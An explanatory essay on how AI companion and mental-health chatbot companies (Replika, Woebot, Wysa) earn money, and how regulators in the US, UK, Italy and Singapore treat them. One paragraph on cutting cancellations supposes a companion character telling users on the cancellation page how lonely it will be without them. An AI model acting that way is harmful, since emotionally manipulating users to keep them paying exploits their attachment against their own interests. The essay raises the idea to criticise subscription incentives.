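Luka, the company behind Replika, has raised about $11 million, roughly a tenth of what Woebot Health raised, but Replika has outlasted Woebot. Replika's basic version is free, and several features require a subscription, according to The Indian Express' *Work stress or late-night overthinking?* (2026). Luka also earns money from in-app gems.

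Reuters reported in March 2023 that Replika had about 250,000 paying subscribers and that a year's subscription cost $69.99. If all of them had paid that price, Luka would have taken in about $17.5 million a year before the app stores' commission. This estimate is rough and more than three years old, but Luka doesn't publish accounts, and most other figures are guesses by market-research firms. The company's count of more than 42 million users is less useful for estimating income, because it presumably includes people who tried the app once years ago.

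Luka offered romantic relationships and, until February 2023, erotic role-play only to paying subscribers. Kuyda has said that few users have romantic relationships with their companions, but De Freitas and colleagues cite an estimate of about half.

Both could be right if they describe different groups. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten out of 100 users pay, and six of those ten have a romantic companion. Those six are only 6% of users, but they supply 60% of the subscription income. A company in that position could truthfully describe its product as a friend for everyone and still depend on romantic users for most of its subscription income.

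Paying also gave these users some power because, unlike Woebot's users, they had subscriptions they could cancel. After Luka removed erotic role-play, it soon restored the feature for existing users. Nobody outside Luka knows how much cancellations influenced that decision compared with users' distress.

Three companies are too few to show which design is the better business. Companion apps also fail, as Soulmate did when it closed in 2023, and choosing Replika for its fame leaves such failures out of the comparison.

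### What a subscription rewards

Suppose a companion app costs $10 a month and 10% of its subscribers cancel each month. Out of 100 people who sign up, all 100 pay in the first month, 90 in the second, 81 in the third, and so on. Adding up all the months gives a simple formula:

average income per subscriber = monthly price ÷ monthly cancellation rate

If a subscription is $10 a month and 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber brings in $10 ÷ 0.10, or $100. If the company can cut cancellations to 5%, that average rises to $200. Someone who feels better and leaves after two months brings in $20.

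Advertising costs make recovery look even worse for the company. If it spends $30 on advertising for each new subscriber, it has $170 left from the average subscriber at the lower cancellation rate and $70 at the higher one, but loses $10 on the person who got better.

Subscription revenue doesn't depend on minutes of use. A subscriber who talks to their companion for four hours a night pays the same $10 as one who only says good night, and costs more to serve because each generated reply uses computing power. An app funded by advertising earns more from long sessions, whereas one with a flat subscription benefits from users who can't bring themselves to leave, which is much closer to attachment. Kuyda therefore gives up less by rejecting screen time as a measure of success than the head of an advertising business would.

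Luka could reduce cancellations in good ways, by making the character better at remembering what people tell it or at getting them to see their friends, so that they find the subscription worth the money. It could also have the character tell people who open the cancellation page how lonely it will be without them. Either approach might cut the cancellation rate from 10% to 5%, and Luka's financial accounts would look the same.

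Still, a subscriber may stay because the app helps. An elderly widower who pays $10 a month for ten years will have spent $1,200, which was probably a good purchase if the app made his evenings better than television would have. He also decides every month whether the app is still worth $10, a decision that users don't make when an employer buys the app. But continued payment doesn't prove that the app helps, because people also keep paying when they are dependent on it or have forgotten about the payment.

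The incentive to keep users subscribed comes more from how an app charges than from its design. Wysa has it too when people buy the premium version for themselves, since a user who has learned enough in three months has no reason to renew. A skill-teaching company could avoid this by charging $60 once for an eight-week course. It would then earn the same whether someone finished in three weeks or needed all eight, and it would want graduates who recommended the course to friends. A one-time fee works less well for a companion app, because people who want company will want it again next year, and a developer that has already been paid has little reason to keep the servers running.

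### What an institution rewards

A fixed fee from a health service removes the reward for keeping people subscribed. Under the British licence, Wysa gets £1.80 to £4 for each licence holder, whether they open the app once or every night during their 12 months of access. But the fee doesn't reward teaching either, because Wysa would earn just as much from someone who learned nothing.

The company needs the buyer to renew, and that depends on what the buyer can see. According to the marketplace listing, buyers get figures on downloads, returning users, mood scores, helpfulness ratings, the most common difficulties and the most used tools. They get clinical outcome scores only "if used". Someone who has learned enough and left lowers the number of returning users, so a manager deciding whether to renew could easily take a hundred such people as a sign that the app had failed.

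Woebot Health offered insurers similar evidence in its 2024 booklet, which advertised that 48% of users had three or more sessions and 94% rated its educational tools positively. These figures don't measure whether an insurer's members could now manage a bad week alone. The company also offered to help document insurance claims that involve problems such as housing or money.

Singapore's experience suggests that even a payer with nothing to sell can find it hard to measure whether an app improves users' health. Wysa's chatbot runs on mindline.sg, a public mental health site. In *Usage of Mindline.sg and Effectiveness in Linking Users to Appropriate Care* (2025), the health ministry told Parliament that monthly visitors had risen by 82% since 2022, to more than 50,000, and that people had completed 795,000 self-help exercises since 2020. The ministry doesn't track users' health because they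 are anonymous. It relies instead on surveys, in which over 80% of people who used Wysa's cognitive exercises found them helpful.

Wysa's anonymity is one of its best features for someone who is ashamed of needing help, but it also makes it very difficult to find that person six months later and ask how they are coping. A payer who wants to reward lasting capability has to get some users to give up a little privacy, perhaps by asking for volunteers to leave an email address.

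Low price is another reason to buy these apps. A health service with a long waiting list can offer every patient an app for a few pounds, and can truthfully say that everyone waiting has been offered something. A mid-2026 version of Wysa's homepage leads with savings in staff time, including 30 minutes per assessment and 1,927 clinical hours at a single service. Those hours are valuable if therapists spend them with patients. But they come from faster intake, so the service would save them even if patients learned nothing from the exercises.

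Some payers have a financial stake in whether people recover. Travelers sells workers' compensation insurance, so it saves money when an injured employee goes back to work sooner. Wysa says that physically injured employees who used its app returned one-third faster than those without AI support. Wysa's announcement doesn't include an explanation of how Travelers chose the people it compared, and workers who chose to use an app may have been more motivated or less badly hurt. Even so, this payer's interests are closer to the user's than one would guess from a dashboard of returning visitors, although an insurer also saves money when someone goes back before they are ready.

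The American government is trying a more direct approach. Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It* (2026) reports that Medicare's innovation centre planned to start a pilot in July 2026 that pays companies, including some with mental health chatbots, modest fixed rates tied to health outcomes. If the pilot pays for a lower depression score in week eight, it will reward cheerful daily messages as much as teaching. Paying for results measured after people have stopped using the bot would reward teaching skills, but companies would have to wait months to be paid, which is hard for a small firm that is already losing money.

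### Rules that depend on the claim

Regulators decide which rules apply to an app largely by what the company says it is for. In the United States, software intended to treat depression is a medical device, and the FDA can demand evidence that it is safe and works. An app that promises to help people manage everyday stress can usually count as a general wellness product, which the agency mostly leaves alone. Replika's maker offers friendship and says the app isn't therapy, so it has had little reason to approach the FDA.

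This puts the heavier burden on the company that tries to show its product works as a treatment. Woebot Health spent years on trials and a device application. A rival could teach the same exercises, call them self-care and start selling at once. The FDA's caution is reasonable, because someone with severe depression may put off seeing a doctor if an app claims to treat it. But the burden encourages companies to avoid claiming that their products are treatments. Talkspace, an online therapy company, calls its new bot a "safe AI mental health guide" and says the bot doesn't provide treatment. Wysa describes its support as clinically backed, but states in small print on the same page that it cannot offer medical or clinical advice.

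Users may not notice the distinction. The headline of Shastri (2025), *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, is about people who treat a start-up's bot as a therapist, which makes its chief executive uneasy.

Generative bots add another difficulty because nobody can list in advance everything they will say. An FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss how to assess them for mental health, and the agency had authorised none by then. Britain also sorts software by risk. Wysa's referral assistant is in the lowest class of medical device, while a competitor, Limbic Access, which also predicts diagnoses, is in a higher one.

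Several American states have gone further than the FDA. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as notes and scheduling. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so whether a thought exercise is legal there may depend partly on how the company describes it. Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are AI. It also limited how they can earn money by restricting the sale of users' health information and advertising in the conversation.

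Singapore has mostly chosen to compete with unsuitable chatbots. In *Use of AI Chatbots for Counselling and Mental Health Support* (2026), the health ministry said that tracking people's use of chatbots for counselling was no longer practical, and that generative chatbots were generally no replacement for qualified care. It wants people to use mindline.sg and its other services instead, because they are as anonymous and easy to reach as chatbots and can refer people for further help. A free public service doesn't depend on subscriptions, but its managers still have to justify its budget.

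Companion apps have run into different laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million, about half of all the money the company had raised. It found that Luka lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had not explained its practices adequately and did not check users' ages, although Luka said Replika was for adults. An app that protected users' data and kept children out could make adults just as dependent without breaking those rules.

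California's law deals more directly with the relationship between user and chatbot. Since January 2026 it has covered chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. That describes Replika almost exactly, and it might also describe a warm skill-teaching bot with a good memory. Operators must make clear that the character is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York has a similar law, which requires companion apps to remind adults as well as children that the companion isn't human.

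An earlier version of the California bill would have required operators to take steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. Companies in California must disclose that their companion apps are machines and be prepared for a crisis, but they can still profit from users' reluctance to cancel.
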